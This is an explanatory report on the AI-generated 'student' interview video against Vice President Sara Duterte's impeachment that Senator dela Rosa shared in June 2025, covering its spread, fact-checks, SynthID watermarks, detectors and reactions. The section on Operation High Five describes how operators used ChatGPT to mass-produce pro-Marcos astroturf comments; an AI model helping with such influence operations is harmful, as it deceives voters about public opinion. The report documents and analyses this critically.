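# The AI-Generated Student Video Shared by Philippine Senator Ronald dela Rosa, June 2025

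## The impeachment case and AI disinformation in the Philippines before June 2025

On 14 June 2025 a Facebook page called AY GRABE posted an AI-generated street interview in which three "students" spoke against the impeachment of the Philippine vice president, Sara Duterte. Senator Ronald "Bato" dela Rosa, who was to be a judge at her trial, shared it the next day. When people objected that the students did not exist, he replied that the students' point stood whether or not AI had made the clip.

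Sara Duterte is the daughter of Rodrigo Duterte, president from 2016 to 2022. She was a frontrunner for the presidency in 2022 but chose to run for vice president alongside Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and the pair won by a landslide, according to Gulf News' *7 articles of impeachment against Vice President Sara Duterte*. By February 2025 the two had been feuding openly for months, according to International IDEA's *Philippines* (2025), a briefing by an intergovernmental body that monitors democracy. In March, Philippine authorities arrested her father, whom the International Criminal Court (ICC) accuses of crimes against humanity in his war on drugs.

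Dela Rosa is a longtime ally of the Duterte family. He ran the Davao City police in 2012 and 2013, first under Mayor Sara Duterte and then under her father. As national police chief from 2016 to 2018, he oversaw the drug war, for which the ICC later issued a warrant against him too. He entered the Senate in 2019 and won a second term in the midterm election of 12 May 2025.

### The case in the House and the Senate

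The Philippine House of Representatives impeaches, or formally accuses, an official, and the Senate then sits as an impeachment court, with the senators as judges. A complaint normally passes through a House committee first, but if at least a third of all House members sign it, it becomes the Articles of Impeachment at once and, in the Constitution's words, "trial by the Senate shall forthwith proceed". Conviction takes two thirds of the Senate, or 16 of its 24 members, GMA News reported. A convicted official loses office, and the Constitution also allows a ban on holding any other. The ban could matter more to Duterte than removal, because she announced in February 2026 that she would run for president in 2028.

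The House impeached Duterte on 5 February 2025, its last session day before the campaign break. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (2025) counted 215 signatures from 306 members, more than double the 102 needed, and reported that House leaders had gathered them to bypass the committee. The public was more evenly divided. In a January survey by the pollster Social Weather Stations, four in ten Filipinos agreed that Duterte should be impeached.

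The complaint had seven articles. One alleged a conspiracy to assassinate Marcos, his wife Liza and the House Speaker, Martin Romualdez. Duterte had said in a broadcast that she had instructed someone to kill the three if she were killed, adding "No joke", as quoted in PhilSTAR L!fe's *The 7 articles of impeachment against Vice President Sara Duterte*. Another article concerned P612.5 million in confidential funds, which are public money for sensitive activities, with looser disclosure rules than ordinary spending. The complainants alleged that Duterte had misused the funds as vice president and education secretary and had accounted for them with questionable documents. One of the invented students would take up this charge in June. A third article accused her of handing out cash in the education department. Duterte denies wrongdoing.

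The senators took their oaths as judges four months later, on 10 June, and dela Rosa moved to dismiss the case the same day. The Constitution bars initiating impeachment proceedings against the same official more than once within a year, and various groups had already filed three complaints against Duterte in December 2024. Licsi (2025) reported in *Senate returns impeachment complaint vs Sara Duterte to House of Representatives* that dela Rosa argued these complaints counted, even though they never got past the committee stage.

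Senator Alan Peter Cayetano softened the motion so that it sent the articles back to the House "without dismissing or terminating the case". It passed by 18 votes to 5, with dela Rosa in favour. According to *Uncertainty as Senate votes to return Sara Duterte's impeachment case to House* (Chi, 2025), the motion required the House to certify that it had respected the one-year rule, and the next House, due to convene in July, to confirm that it still wanted to pursue the case. Senator Risa Hontiveros, who voted no, objected that the Constitution does not provide for such a "return" and that the Senate's duty was to try and decide the case. Senator Sherwin Gatchalian wanted both sides to argue the constitutional question in an open trial.

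On 11 June, the House responded by adopting a resolution certifying that the impeachment complied with the Constitution (SunStar, *House certifies Sara Duterte's impeachment compliant with Constitution*, 2025). It also put off accepting the returned articles until the impeachment court had answered the prosecutors' questions about the return (Manila Bulletin, 2025). When the student video appeared three days later, the case was stuck between the two chambers, and dela Rosa had already tried to end it. His legal objection had some basis. The Supreme Court threw out the 2025 articles that July, partly because of the one-year rule, though it did not rule on whether the charges were true. Duterte's accusers filed new complaints in 2026 (GMA News, *Impeachment proceedings vs. Vice President Sara Duterte*).

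### The polvoron video

AI-made video had appeared in the dispute between the two camps almost a year earlier. On 22 July 2024, the day of Marcos's State of the Nation Address, the vlogger Claire Contreras, known as "Maharlika", released a video at a gathering of Duterte allies in Los Angeles. It shows a man who looks like the president sniffing white powder. It became known as the "polvoron" video, after a crumbly sweet whose name was a euphemism for cocaine. Harry Roque, once Rodrigo Duterte's spokesman, had assured supporters beforehand that the footage was "not AI" and had passed authentication.

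The cybercrime offices of the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI) and the national police compared the man's face with Marcos's and announced the next day that he was "definitely not" the president. Both agencies are part of Marcos's government, so their word alone would have persuaded few of his opponents, but outside checks supported their finding. The news site Rappler ran a copy through a commercial detection tool, which gave 81.8 per cent confidence that someone had swapped the face. In September the fact-checking organisation VERA Files asked the India-based Deepfakes Analysis Unit to examine the footage, including a sharper copy that Contreras had since released, and the unit also found signs of a face swap. In her defence, Contreras held up a printed report of five tests, but she did not name the experts or software behind it.

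In April 2025 the NBI filed charges of inciting to sedition against Contreras and Roque. Contreras also faced charges of cyber libel and computer-related forgery. Roque had earlier defended his posting of the video as free speech.

The polvoron video was a familiar kind of deepfake, AI-altered footage that passes for a real recording of a real person. The person shown can deny such a video, and fact-checkers can compare it with that person's real face. Neither is possible with a synthetic persona, an AI-generated person who depicts nobody real, so fact-checkers have to rely on flaws in the picture, watermarks and the history of the account that posted it. A deepfake of Marcos harms Marcos himself, whereas a video of an invented student giving an opinion makes that opinion look more popular than it may be.

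### Comelec's rules for AI in the campaign

Four days before the polvoron video came out, Comelec, the Philippine election commission, held a public consultation on AI in the coming midterm campaign. Galaura (2024) reported that Ona Caritos of the Legal Network for Truthful Elections argued there for transparency rather than control of content, since a ban on AI would be hard to enforce on social media. Comelec moved partly toward this position. *No absolute ban of AI from poll campaign* quotes Comelec's chairman, George Garcia, telling a senator that the commission would not "absolutely prohibit" AI because it could be helpful if people used it properly.

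Comelec's *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024), usually known as Resolution 11064, date from 17 September 2024. They required candidates and parties to disclose any use of AI in their campaign material, explain what they had manipulated and how far, and confirm that everyone depicted had consented. Videos needed the notice in both writing and speech, at the beginning and at the end. The consent requirement shows that the rules were aimed mainly at fakes of real people, since a synthetic persona depicts nobody who could consent.

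A list of prohibited acts went further and applied to "any individual", not only to candidates. It included:

- using bots, fake accounts or sham grassroots groups
- coordinated posting meant to deceive the public
- creating and spreading deepfakes, or real footage deliberately placed in a false context
- using AI content without the required disclosure

Each of these was an offence only if the person was spreading false information for or against a candidate or party, or about the election system, during the election and campaign period. Comelec set the election period at 12 January to 11 June 2025.

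Comelec at first also required private individuals to register campaign pages they ran. It dropped this requirement in November 2024 after participants in consultations raised the issue of private citizens' freedom of expression, according to PTV News' *Comelec registration not required for private online accounts*.

### What fact-checkers counted

Tsek.ph, a coalition of Philippine fact-checkers, tallied the altered media its partners found between 11 February and 10 May 2025, the campaign period for national posts. *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025) reports 35 separate claims, 11 of which probably involved deepfake technology. The other 24 were "shallowfakes", such as spliced clips, doctored photographs and made-up social media posts, which need only ordinary editing tools. Eight of the shallowfakes were about Duterte's impeachment, and some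 of these misrepresented public opinion of it.

Most of the 11 deepfakes depicted real people. One showed the first lady dancing in a video for Duterte's Senate candidates, another showed Elon Musk feuding with Marcos, and a third attributed a statement about Rodrigo Duterte to the basketball player LeBron James. But one Facebook video used a generic AI avatar to endorse Apollo Quiboloy, a detained religious leader who was running for the Senate with Duterte's backing. Synthetic personas had therefore appeared in Philippine politics before the student clip, though a single example does not show how common they were.

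The effect of all this on voters is harder to establish. Disinformation had only a limited impact on the campaign, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Final Report* (2025), although the people the observers consulted had expected it to dominate. The observers credited Comelec, the platforms and the fact-checkers with limiting it. VERA Files and Rappler reviewed 57 election-related posts during the campaign. Comelec sent Meta, Facebook's owner, 1,326 removal requests, and Meta approved 94 per cent of them within a day. The observers also thought that journalists and politicians defined disinformation too loosely and so overestimated it.

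All these figures cover only what someone detected. The mission heard that troll farms, groups of paid commenters, had become harder to spot because they no longer posted identical messages and hashtags. Chi (2025) reports in *Disinformation had ‘limited impact’ on polls* that the mission's social media analyst, Lukasz Widla-Domaradzki, said the "full picture" of paid influence was outside its scope. In early 2025, a record 67 per cent of Filipinos were concerned about false information online, according to Tsek.ph's *Filipino concern over online disinfo hits record high*.

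### Operation High Five

On 5 June 2025, nine days before the student video, OpenAI disclosed one such network working for the other side. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that praised Marcos and attacked Sara Duterte. OpenAI linked them to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing firm in the Philippines, and named the operation "High Five" for its emojis and cheerful tone.

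The operators had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies, then write comments in bulk on each theme. The comments were in English and Taglish (a mix of Tagalog and English) and were usually ten words or fewer. Some called the vice president "Princess Fiona", perhaps after the character in *Shrek*. Dozens of TikTok accounts with almost no followers posted the comments under videos on five channels that the operators ran, probably to make those channels look popular. On Facebook, accounts with no friends left comments under stories from mainstream news outlets. The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the whole service.

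OpenAI found thousands of the operation's comments, but none had drawn more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. Under one news post, the operation wrote several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments. Its videos had anywhere from under 100 to more than a million views, although OpenAI warned that fake activity made those figures unreliable. OpenAI placed the operation in the second of six categories on a scale of impact, meaning that there was little sign of real people picking up or widely sharing the content.

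OpenAI could see the operators' prompts, so its description of their methods is strong evidence, but its evidence about who paid for the work is weaker. The company mentioned a "presumed current client" without naming one, and nothing it published ties Malacañang, the president's office, to the work. Comm&Sense had not answered the Philippine Daily Inquirer's request for comment when the newspaper published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*.

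High Five's commenters and the students in the June video were both meant to look like ordinary Filipinos expressing an opinion. Hardly anyone noticed the ten-word comments, but copies of the student interview, which had faces and voices, drew millions of views within days.

### Whether election rules reached the student video

AY GRABE posted the student video on 14 June, according to VERA Files' *Clip of students calling VP Sara impeachment ‘selective justice’ is AI-GENERATED* (2025). That was 33 days after the vote and three days after the election period ended, so Comelec's list of prohibited acts no longer applied.

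An earlier date would probably not have brought the clip under Comelec's rules. Comelec's definition of a deepfake was broad enough to include it, since it covered realistic AI fabrications of "people, events, or statements" and did not require that the person be real. But the clip was not linked to an election. Duterte was not a candidate in May, and the invented students talked about her impeachment, not about how anyone should vote. Comelec might have had a case if someone had used the clip in April to promote senators who opposed the impeachment. For its penalties, the resolution relied on a provision of the Omnibus Election Code that is narrower still and punishes false reports about such things as ballots, polling places and the general conduct of an election. Dela Rosa's sharing of the video on 15 June fell outside these rules for the same reasons.

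## The student video, its spread and the fact-checks

The clip looks like a man-on-the-street interview. Boys in white school uniforms stand on a street, with vendors and tricycles (motorcycle taxis with sidecars) behind them. MindaNews' *After Bato and Baste's AI shares* (2025), a fact-check by a news service in the southern Philippines, includes a full transcript. The interviewer asks a boy in Filipino whether he is in favour of Vice President Sara's impeachment. He says no, and when asked why, he answers in English, "Because it is obviously politically motivated."

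In the next answer, which mixes Tagalog and English, the boy says that many people in government have confidential funds, some in the billions. "But why single out the VP?" he asks. "They want justice, but their justice is selective." The last answer is that politicians who are serious about cleaning up the government should "investigate all", including themselves. None of this denies the charge that Duterte misused her own confidential funds. Philstar's *Dela Rosa draws flak over AI video of students* (2025) called the argument "whataboutism", because it points to other offices' funds instead of addressing the charge.

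News reports disagree on how many students appear in the video. VERA Files counted three, as did the news agency AFP, according to Tsek.ph's summary of its fact-check. Rappler's *Video of students opposing Sara Duterte impeachment is AI-generated* (2025) counted two and said the first boy returned to give the last answer. MindaNews could not decide, partly because the speakers of the second and third answers sounded alike. The video was probably made by joining several short clips, which may explain the confusion. Veo 3, the version of Google's AI video generator available that June, typically made eight-second clips, and a character could look or sound different from one to the next.

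The reported length also varies, from 29 seconds in VERA Files to 30 in Philstar and 40 in Rappler. The reporters may have timed different copies, since some accounts re-uploaded the video with their own reactions added, but none of the three outlets explains the difference.

### The page behind the clip

AY GRABE has been on Facebook since 2022 and typically posts pro-Duterte content, some of it made with AI, according to MindaNews. VERA Files found that the page describes itself as featuring "ideas, opinions, news, stories and events through the use ...", and the post with the student video carried the hashtag #AI. Philstar called the disclaimers on the page's videos subtle.

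The page's anonymous administrator declined an interview with AFP but told the agency that he had taken his AI characters' opinions from real students, according to *AI fakes duel over VP Duterte impeachment in Philippines* (2025), an AFP story carried by The Peninsula. The story names no such students. Even if they exist, viewers could not know how many he had listened to, or whether others had disagreed.

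### How far the video spread

AY GRABE posted the video on Saturday, 14 June. MindaNews reported that Sebastian "Baste" Duterte, the vice president's brother and then mayor of Davao City, shared it that afternoon, but Cruz gave the date as 15 June in *Progressive, IT groups criticize a senator for spreading AI-generated ‘fake news’*. Duterte wrote, "And the liberals say they have Gen Z support. Come on." MindaNews was unsure whether he meant it seriously, since he often used the page he posted it on to mock opponents, and its profile picture showed President Marcos's son Sandro. Carigma (2025) reported in *Dela Rosa spreads AI-flagged content backing VP Sara; draws public backlash* that he later deleted the post.

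Dela Rosa shared the video at 7:49 on Sunday morning. His caption began "Mabuti pa ang mga bata nakakaintindi sa mga pangyayari", which Philstar translated as "Even the children understand what's happening". It continued, "Makinig kayo mga yellow at mga komunista!" (Listen up, you yellows and communists!). "Yellows" are supporters of the Liberal Party and the Aquino family, longtime opponents of the Dutertes.

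By the next morning, Dela Rosa's post had 33,900 reactions, according to *Dela Rosa ridiculed over AI video on Sara Duterte impeachment* (Cabato, 2025) in the Philippine Daily Inquirer. The table compares the counts for his post with those for the original and its copies.

| Post | Time of count | Views | Reactions | Shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AY GRABE's original | 15 June, 9:15 pm | not given | 111,000 | 62,000 | MindaNews |
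| AY GRABE's original | 16 June or later | 7.3 million | 116,000 | 67,000 | Rappler |
| AY GRABE's original | 16 June or later | 7.6 million | not given | 68,000 | Philstar |
| Facebook re-uploads, combined | 18 June | 8.6 million | 136,000 | 57,100 | VERA Files |
| One TikTok copy | not given | 590,000 | not given | not given | Tsek.ph |
| Dela Rosa's post | 16 June, 9:38 am | not given | 33,900 | 2,900 | Cabato |
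| Dela Rosa's post | 16 June, 11 pm | not given | 39,000 | 3,200 | MindaNews |
| Sebastian Duterte's post | 16 June, 11 pm | not given | 9,700 | 1,000 | MindaNews |

Rappler does not name the page whose views it counted, but its figures and the posting date fit AY GRABE's original. The 8.6 million views VERA Files counted must be separate from these, because the re-uploads together had fewer shares than the original alone. The video therefore had about 16 million views on Facebook within five days, though anyone who saw two copies is counted twice.

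Dela Rosa's post had about a twentieth as many shares as the original and about a third as many reactions. The number of extra views it brought is unknown, because the reports give no view count for it and some of his followers may have gone on to watch the original. The earliest count for the original dates from 13 hours after he shared the video, so it doesn't show how popular the video was before then.

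### How fact-checkers identified it

Facebook users were the first to point out that the video was AI-made, many of them in the comments under dela Rosa's post. EXE Tech Solutions, a technology page based in Quezon City, circled the video's flaws in a post titled "EVEN SENATORS CAN BE FOOLED BY AI". By Sunday evening the page's post had 10,000 shares, three times as many as dela Rosa's had a day later.

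The flaws were mostly in the lettering. One student's shirt had unreadable text and two different logos, and the vendors' signs and the tricycles' number plates were garbled. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, the Indian group that had examined the polvoron video, told VERA Files that the plates should have been legible in such a sharp picture. AFP also noticed overly smooth hair and teeth.

Garbled lettering in an otherwise sharp picture is good evidence of AI, because a camera would have recorded real words. But heavy compression can blur lettering in genuine footage, and a better generator may leave no such errors, so a clean picture would not have proved that the students were real. The eight-second limit on Veo's clips, which MindaNews advised readers to look for, is a weaker clue because human editors also cut every few seconds.

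#### The watermarks

The word "Veo" appeared in the bottom right corner of the video. AFP called it "barely discernible", but viewers could see it without special tools, and it suggested which program might have made the video. Such a mark is not conclusive on its own, since anyone with editing software can crop it out or add it to real footage.

Google also puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, into what its AI tools produce. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the version for images and video frames works. After the generator finishes an image, a second program, the encoder, alters it slightly to add the watermark, which a matching decoder can later detect. Google trained the system to withstand everyday changes such as compression, which matters for a video that people repeatedly download and re-upload.

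Google had announced its checking tool less than four weeks before the student video appeared. Kohli (2025) wrote in *SynthID Detector* on 20 May that the tool would go first to a group of early testers and that video checks would follow in the coming weeks. VERA Files, one of the testers, found SynthID in 23 of the student video's 29 seconds, including the whole interview. It did not say what the other six seconds contained, but they could not have included a genuine answer from a student.

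Dela Rosa and most other viewers could not have run this check in June 2025. Google has since opened the tool to everyone, and it now also detects content from partners such as OpenAI, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

#### The detectors

Other fact-checkers used AI detectors, programs that estimate from a file's features whether AI made it. Rappler used Deepware, which rated the video "suspicious". The Deepfakes Analysis Unit used WasItAI, AIorNot and IsItAI, which all indicated with high confidence that the video could be AI-generated.

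The fact-checking site PressOne.PH published its result on 24 June in *AI-generated video of a student interview about VP Duterte’s impeachment spreads* (2025). According to the summary on Tsek.ph, which does not name the tool, an AI video detection tool had found strong evidence of manipulation in 89 per cent of the footage. The figure could be a share of the footage, as the summary says, or a score for the whole clip. PressOne.PH reported a whole-clip score, a Deepware "suspicion level" of 73 per cent, when it checked a fake video of dela Rosa dancing in the Senate. Either way, the 89 per cent is not the probability that the video was fake, which would also depend on how often the tool is wrong.

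#### Why the watermark is stronger evidence

A detector measures how closely a file resembles other AI-made files, which real footage can also resemble. A SynthID check tests for a pattern that Google adds and that real footage should not contain. Gowal and colleagues, who work for Google DeepMind and so have an interest in the comparison, wrote that detectors are generally less reliable.

An independent test gives that view some support. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran 200 AI-generated images and 200 ordinary photographs through a SynthID check and four detectors. The SynthID check did not flag any of the photographs. Two of the detectors also flagged none, but the other two wrongly flagged 22 and 38. Ali tested still images and OpenAI's use of SynthID, so these numbers are not error rates for Google's video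 tool. With only 200 photographs, a true error rate of almost 2 per cent could also have gone unnoticed.

The same test shows why a missing watermark proves very little. The SynthID check caught only 36 of the 200 AI images, because OpenAI had begun adding the watermark partway through the week when the images were posted. *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025) pointed out that in June 2025 the tool worked mainly on content from Google's own services. If AY GRABE had used another company's generator, VERA Files would probably have had to rely on the visual flaws and the detectors.

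Detectors are more convincing when several agree. Of the real photographs, 28 per cent were flagged by at least one of Ali's five methods, but only 2 per cent by two or more, and none by three. The agreement of the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's three tools is therefore stronger evidence than the single results from Rappler and PressOne.PH, provided the three tools do not all make the same mistakes.

Finding a SynthID watermark does not prove that a video is wholly generated. Gowal and colleagues conceded that no watermark can be perfectly secure, and they listed forgery among the threats. The mark also shows only that Google's AI created or altered the content, so it cannot by itself rule out an altered recording of a real interview. Here, though, the nonsense lettering throughout the scene points to a wholly generated video. AY GRABE also tagged the post #AI, and the page's administrator described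 the students to AFP as his AI creations.

### Whether the post had an AI label

Rappler and VERA Files disagree about whether the video carried an AI label. Rappler found nothing marking it as AI-generated except the hashtag in the caption, and thought this had led some people to believe the video was real. VERA Files reported on 19 June that Meta had labelled the original post as AI-generated. Meta adds this label when it detects certain technical markers in a file or when the person posting declares the use of AI.

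Both reports could be right if Meta added the label after Rappler looked, or if the two organisations looked at different copies. Neither organisation says when it checked for the label, so it is unclear whether the video had one when dela Rosa shared it on Sunday morning.

According to Cruz, the Computer Professionals' Union, a Philippine group of IT workers, described a third notice, saying that independent fact-checkers on Facebook had already flagged the video as false. Facebook shows these verdicts on whether a post is true separately from its AI label.

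### Whether dela Rosa knew

Dela Rosa's caption is the best evidence that he believed the students were real. He praised "the children" for understanding events and held them up as an example to his opponents, which makes little sense if he knew they did not exist. Philstar concluded only that he "may have been unaware". Esguerra's *Palace scores Bato, Baste for ‘irresponsible’ sharing of AI video* counted him among the viewers who believed the video, but it came from the government's own news agency and cited no statement from him.

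On the other hand, the #AI hashtag and the Veo watermark were visible, so dela Rosa could have known the video was AI-made, though many other viewers missed them. His replies to commenters do not show whether he knew, since he wrote about what would follow "if" the video was AI-made. Even Antonio Bucoy, the spokesman for the House prosecutors, said only that dela Rosa was spreading a lie if he knew the video was fake.

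After dela Rosa shared the video, commenters, including some of his own supporters, told him it was AI-made. By the morning of 16 June, the Inquirer was quoting his replies to them. The post was still up at 11 p.m. that day.

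## Dela Rosa's defence and the replies to it

When commenters told dela Rosa that the students were not real, he answered that it made no difference. He wrote in Filipino that if the video was AI, "the creator has a point", and if it was not, "the kids speaking have a point" (Cabato's translation). He continued in English, "Either way, the point is very clear and I agree with that point." He added that he was agreeing with the message, not the messenger, and would have agreed with a written post too. In another post on 16 June, which Philstar quoted, he said he did not care whether the video was "AI generated or Manobo generated". The Manobo are an Indigenous people of Mindanao, in the southern Philippines.

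Dela Rosa did not apply the same rule to his critics, and rejected their message because of who he thought had sent it. One commenter had asked him to check facts before posting, because Filipinos believe a senator and many people commenting on his post had thought the video was real. He called his critics "yellow and communist trolls" who thought they could win Filipinos over, and asked his followers to help him by laughing.

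### Sara Duterte's profit test

Reporters asked the vice president about the video at a press conference on 16 June. According to *Sara Duterte sees 'no problem' with using AI to generate support* (Chi, 2025), she probably saw no problem with sharing an AI video supporting her as long as nobody made a business of it. She gave the example of an account owner who makes AI content to support a politician but sells nothing. She also accused several unnamed firms of running paid campaigns against her family, which would be unacceptable by her standard, unlike the student video.

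Outsiders would struggle to tell whether someone profits from posting political content. Chi pointed to a 2023 study of political influencers in the 2022 Philippine election, published by the media organisation Internews. It found that even influencers who called themselves volunteers earned money through platforms' creator programmes, and that influencers and their clients relied on anonymity to avoid scrutiny. The administrator of AY GRABE, the page behind the student video, is also anonymous, so viewers cannot tell whether he profits from it.

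Profit also has little to do with whether a video misleads people. According to Davao Today's *Fact checker nixes VP Sara's endorsement of AI video*, Kiara Gorrospe, a reporter and trainer at VERA Files, said the problem was using AI to deceive. She warned that if officials treat AI as a minor ethical issue, ordinary users will do the same. Because her test depends on intent, dela Rosa's case is harder to judge. He probably believed the students were real when he shared the video, so the charge of deception better fits his leaving it up uncorrected after people told him they were not.

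### The Palace, the House and civil society

Claire Castro, the Palace press officer, objected on 16 June that people take what their leaders say as true. She said the least dela Rosa and Sebastian Duterte could do was acknowledge that the video was "false and not authentic" (Cabato, *Palace calls out Bato, Baste for sharing 'fake news'*). She did not insist on a public apology, and said any penalty would depend on each person's role (Amor, 2025, *Palace to gov't officials*). Dela Rosa's defence does not answer Castro's objection, because he could have kept agreeing with the message while telling his followers that the people in the video were not real.

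Castro declined to discuss the message itself when a reporter asked about it. According to GMA News' *Palace urges officials to stop sharing fake news*, she said nobody could call an issue legitimate or illegitimate if it came from fake news or AI.

Antonio Bucoy, the House prosecutors' spokesman, made a similar argument the next day. "If the source is polluted, then the message is polluted," he said in GMA News' *Bato spreading lie by sharing AI video on Sara trial*, and he called the video propaganda that showed dela Rosa's bias. At the same press conference, though, he responded to part of the video's message, arguing that the House would not have impeached Duterte if she had answered its questions about her confidential funds, but that she had refused to take an oath and said the funds were confidential.

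Others in the House were more concerned with the duties of public officials. Representative Zia Alonto Adiong, an assistant majority leader, said that officials who give the public false information disrespect its right to the truth, according to ABS-CBN's *Sharing of AI video against VP Duterte's impeachment trial*. House spokesperson Princess Abante, a lawyer, called dela Rosa's act irresponsible and dangerous, because officials can steer public sentiment. Manila Bulletin's *Abante* (2025) has her remarks in full. She wanted the next Congress to pass a law against fake news. Three House committees had already recommended penalties for creating, publishing or financing false or harmful content online, according to ABS-CBN's *Public officials should set example on responsible use of social media, AI*.

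The Department of Information and Communications Technology suggested that existing law might be enough. Its spokesman, Aboy Paraiso, said people who share deepfakes could be liable under the cybercrime law and mentioned dela Rosa by name, according to Bombo Radyo's *Senator Dela Rosa May Face Liability for Spreading Deepfake Video*. His reasoning was weak because the rule he cited, the "fruit of the poisonous tree", keeps evidence that officials obtained illegally out of court and does not make it a crime to share a video. The report names no specific offence.

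The Computer Professionals' Union, a group of IT workers, said that if a senator could share such a video without consequences, others would feel free to abuse generative AI. It said the technology could now produce convincing video and that people were already using it for disinformation, including in the recent election. Cruz, who reported the statement, also cited a Social Weather Stations survey in which 59 per cent of Filipinos called disinformation a serious concern and 65 per cent found it hard to tell whether information was factual.

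### The call for dela Rosa to step aside

Raoul Manuel, the outgoing representative of the youth party Kabataan, questioned whether dela Rosa was fit to judge the case. He asked how the senator would manage with evidence at a trial if he could not scrutinise a Facebook video. In Manila Bulletin's *Can he even scrutinize evidence?* (2025), he said dela Rosa should "inhibit", the Philippine term for a judge withdrawing from a case. He also said that, with his defence, dela Rosa was telling young people that deceiving others was fine if it got them what they wanted.

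Dela Rosa's failure to notice that the video was AI-generated is a weak reason for him to withdraw from the trial. Many other viewers missed the signs too, and at a trial each side can challenge the other's evidence, so a judge does not have to spot a fake unaided. His reaction after people corrected him is more relevant. He said publicly that he did not care whether the speakers in the video were real, but the senators would have had to decide whether records and people were genuine. The charge about confidential funds rested partly on allegedly questionable documents, and Manuel accused Duterte of inventing recipients.

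Dela Rosa could reply that he was talking about a political opinion and would treat evidence differently. That distinction is fair, but it does not remove the doubt about his impartiality, because he had already moved to dismiss the case five days before he shared the video.

Regine Cabato, a journalist who covers disinformation, told Philstar that lawmakers who vote on an impeachment should rely on verified facts instead of looking for material that confirms their biases. The polling firm WR Numero surveyed 1,418 adults from 29 July to 6 August for its *Philippine Public Opinion Monitor* (2025), and 82 per cent said senator-judges must act fairly and independently. Asked what the senators should base their votes on, 46 per cent chose evidence and 33 per cent chose public opinion. If senators followed public opinion, as the second group preferred, a false picture of it could distort the verdict.

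### Which part of the defence holds

Dela Rosa's defence holds for the students' argument about selective justice, because people can examine an argument for themselves. Anyone can check public budgets to see whether other offices have confidential funds too, and the strength of the complaint about singling out the vice president depends on the reasons for it, not on who gives them. A polluted source ruins testimony because listeners have to trust the witness, but this doesn't apply to arguments. Bucoy's rule about polluted sources is therefore too broad, and so is Castro's refusal to discuss the issue.

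The argument does little to defend Duterte. If other officials have misused confidential funds, investigators should pursue them too, as demanded in the video's last answer, but that is no reason to drop the case against her. Unequal treatment might suggest that the House had political motives, but a politically motivated accusation can still be true.

Dela Rosa's caption made a different claim, which depends on the students being real. By writing that "even the children" understood what was happening, he presented them as proof that young people had seen through the impeachment. Sebastian Duterte did so more openly, in a comment about liberals and their supposed Gen Z support that did not mention confidential funds. If the students do not exist, the video is not evidence of what young people think. At most it shows the opinion of the man who made it, on a page that usually favours the Dutertes.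 When dela Rosa wrote "either way", he defended the video's argument but did not address his claim about young people.

The interview format also affects how people receive the argument. Regine Cabato objected that the medium is part of the message, alluding to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. The Daily Tribune opinion column *Bato's 'message'* called the senator's claim "somehow reasonable" but countered it with McLuhan's view that the form of a message shapes how people perceive it. A street interview gives the impression that an ordinary passer-by holds the opinion and has nothing to gain from it. If dela Rosa had posted the same words as his own, readers would have known that the argument came from an ally of the accused.

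### What real polls found

Social Weather Stations asked 1,200 adults about the impeachment itself from 25 to 29 June, less than two weeks after the video appeared. More opposed the complaint than supported it, according to Daily Tribune's *Majority of Pinoys aware of VP trial* (2025). Pulse Asia's *Ulat ng Bayan Survey* (2025), with another 1,200 adults and almost the same dates, had a similar result. Mindanao Times' *Many Filipinos do not support impeachment vs VP Sara* reported a similar result from a WR Numero survey in February.

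Pollsters got very different answers when they asked whether Duterte should respond to the charges or stand trial. The results come from the Pulse Asia survey and three news reports: Manila Bulletin's *66% of Filipinos want VP Sara to address impeachment charges* (2025), Daily Guardian's *Most Filipinos Want VP Sara Duterte to Face Impeachment Trial* and GMA News' *OCTA poll*.

| Pollster and date (2025) | Question | Yes or agree | No or disagree | Undecided | Source |
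|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WR Numero, 10–18 February | House's decision to impeach | 33% | 47% | 20% | Mindanao Times |
| Social Weather Stations, 25–29 June | Impeachment complaint | 32% | 42% | 18% | Daily Tribune |
| Pulse Asia, 26–30 June | Filing of the case in the Senate | 36% | 44% | 19% | Pulse Asia |
| WR Numero, April | Should she face trial? | 90% | 10% | not given | Daily Guardian |
| Social Weather Stations, 25–29 June | Must she address the charges? | 66% | not given | not given | Manila Bulletin |
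| Pulse Asia, 26–30 June | Should she answer the cases? | 66% | 20% | 13% | Pulse Asia |
| OCTA Research, July | Should she face trial? | 80% | 14% | 7% | GMA News |

The two sets of answers are compatible, since someone can think the House was wrong to impeach Duterte and still want her to answer the charges. Wording may also have raised some of the figures. In a question commissioned by the Stratbase Group, Social Weather Stations asked whether respondents agreed that Duterte should address the charges so that she could answer the corruption allegations, which gave them a reason to agree.

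So Dela Rosa could have cited real people for the claim that many Filipinos opposed the impeachment. Castro said the Palace respected the Social Weather Stations result, according to GMA News' *Palace on SWS poll*. But opposition varied by region. Pulse Asia found that 85 per cent of people in Mindanao, the Dutertes' home region, disagreed with filing the case, while in Luzon outside Metro Manila 48 per cent agreed with it. Nationally, agreement had risen by eight points since March and disagreement had fallen by six.

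#### What young people thought

The polls are less useful for checking the claim about young people. Pulse Asia broke down its answers by area and social class, not by age. The closest figures from 2025 are in WR Numero's survey of July and August, which asked about the Supreme Court's decision to throw out the case. Among people aged 30 and below, 43 per cent disagreed with the ruling and 19 per cent agreed, compared with 34 and 27 per cent of all adults, according to Daily Guardian's *Survey shows Filipinos split on VP Sara impeachment ruling*. Young adults were more critical of a ruling that favoured Duterte, although 37 per cent of them were unsure. Disagreeing with the ruling does not necessarily mean wanting her removed, and 76 per cent of all respondents said they had only partial knowledge of the case or none.

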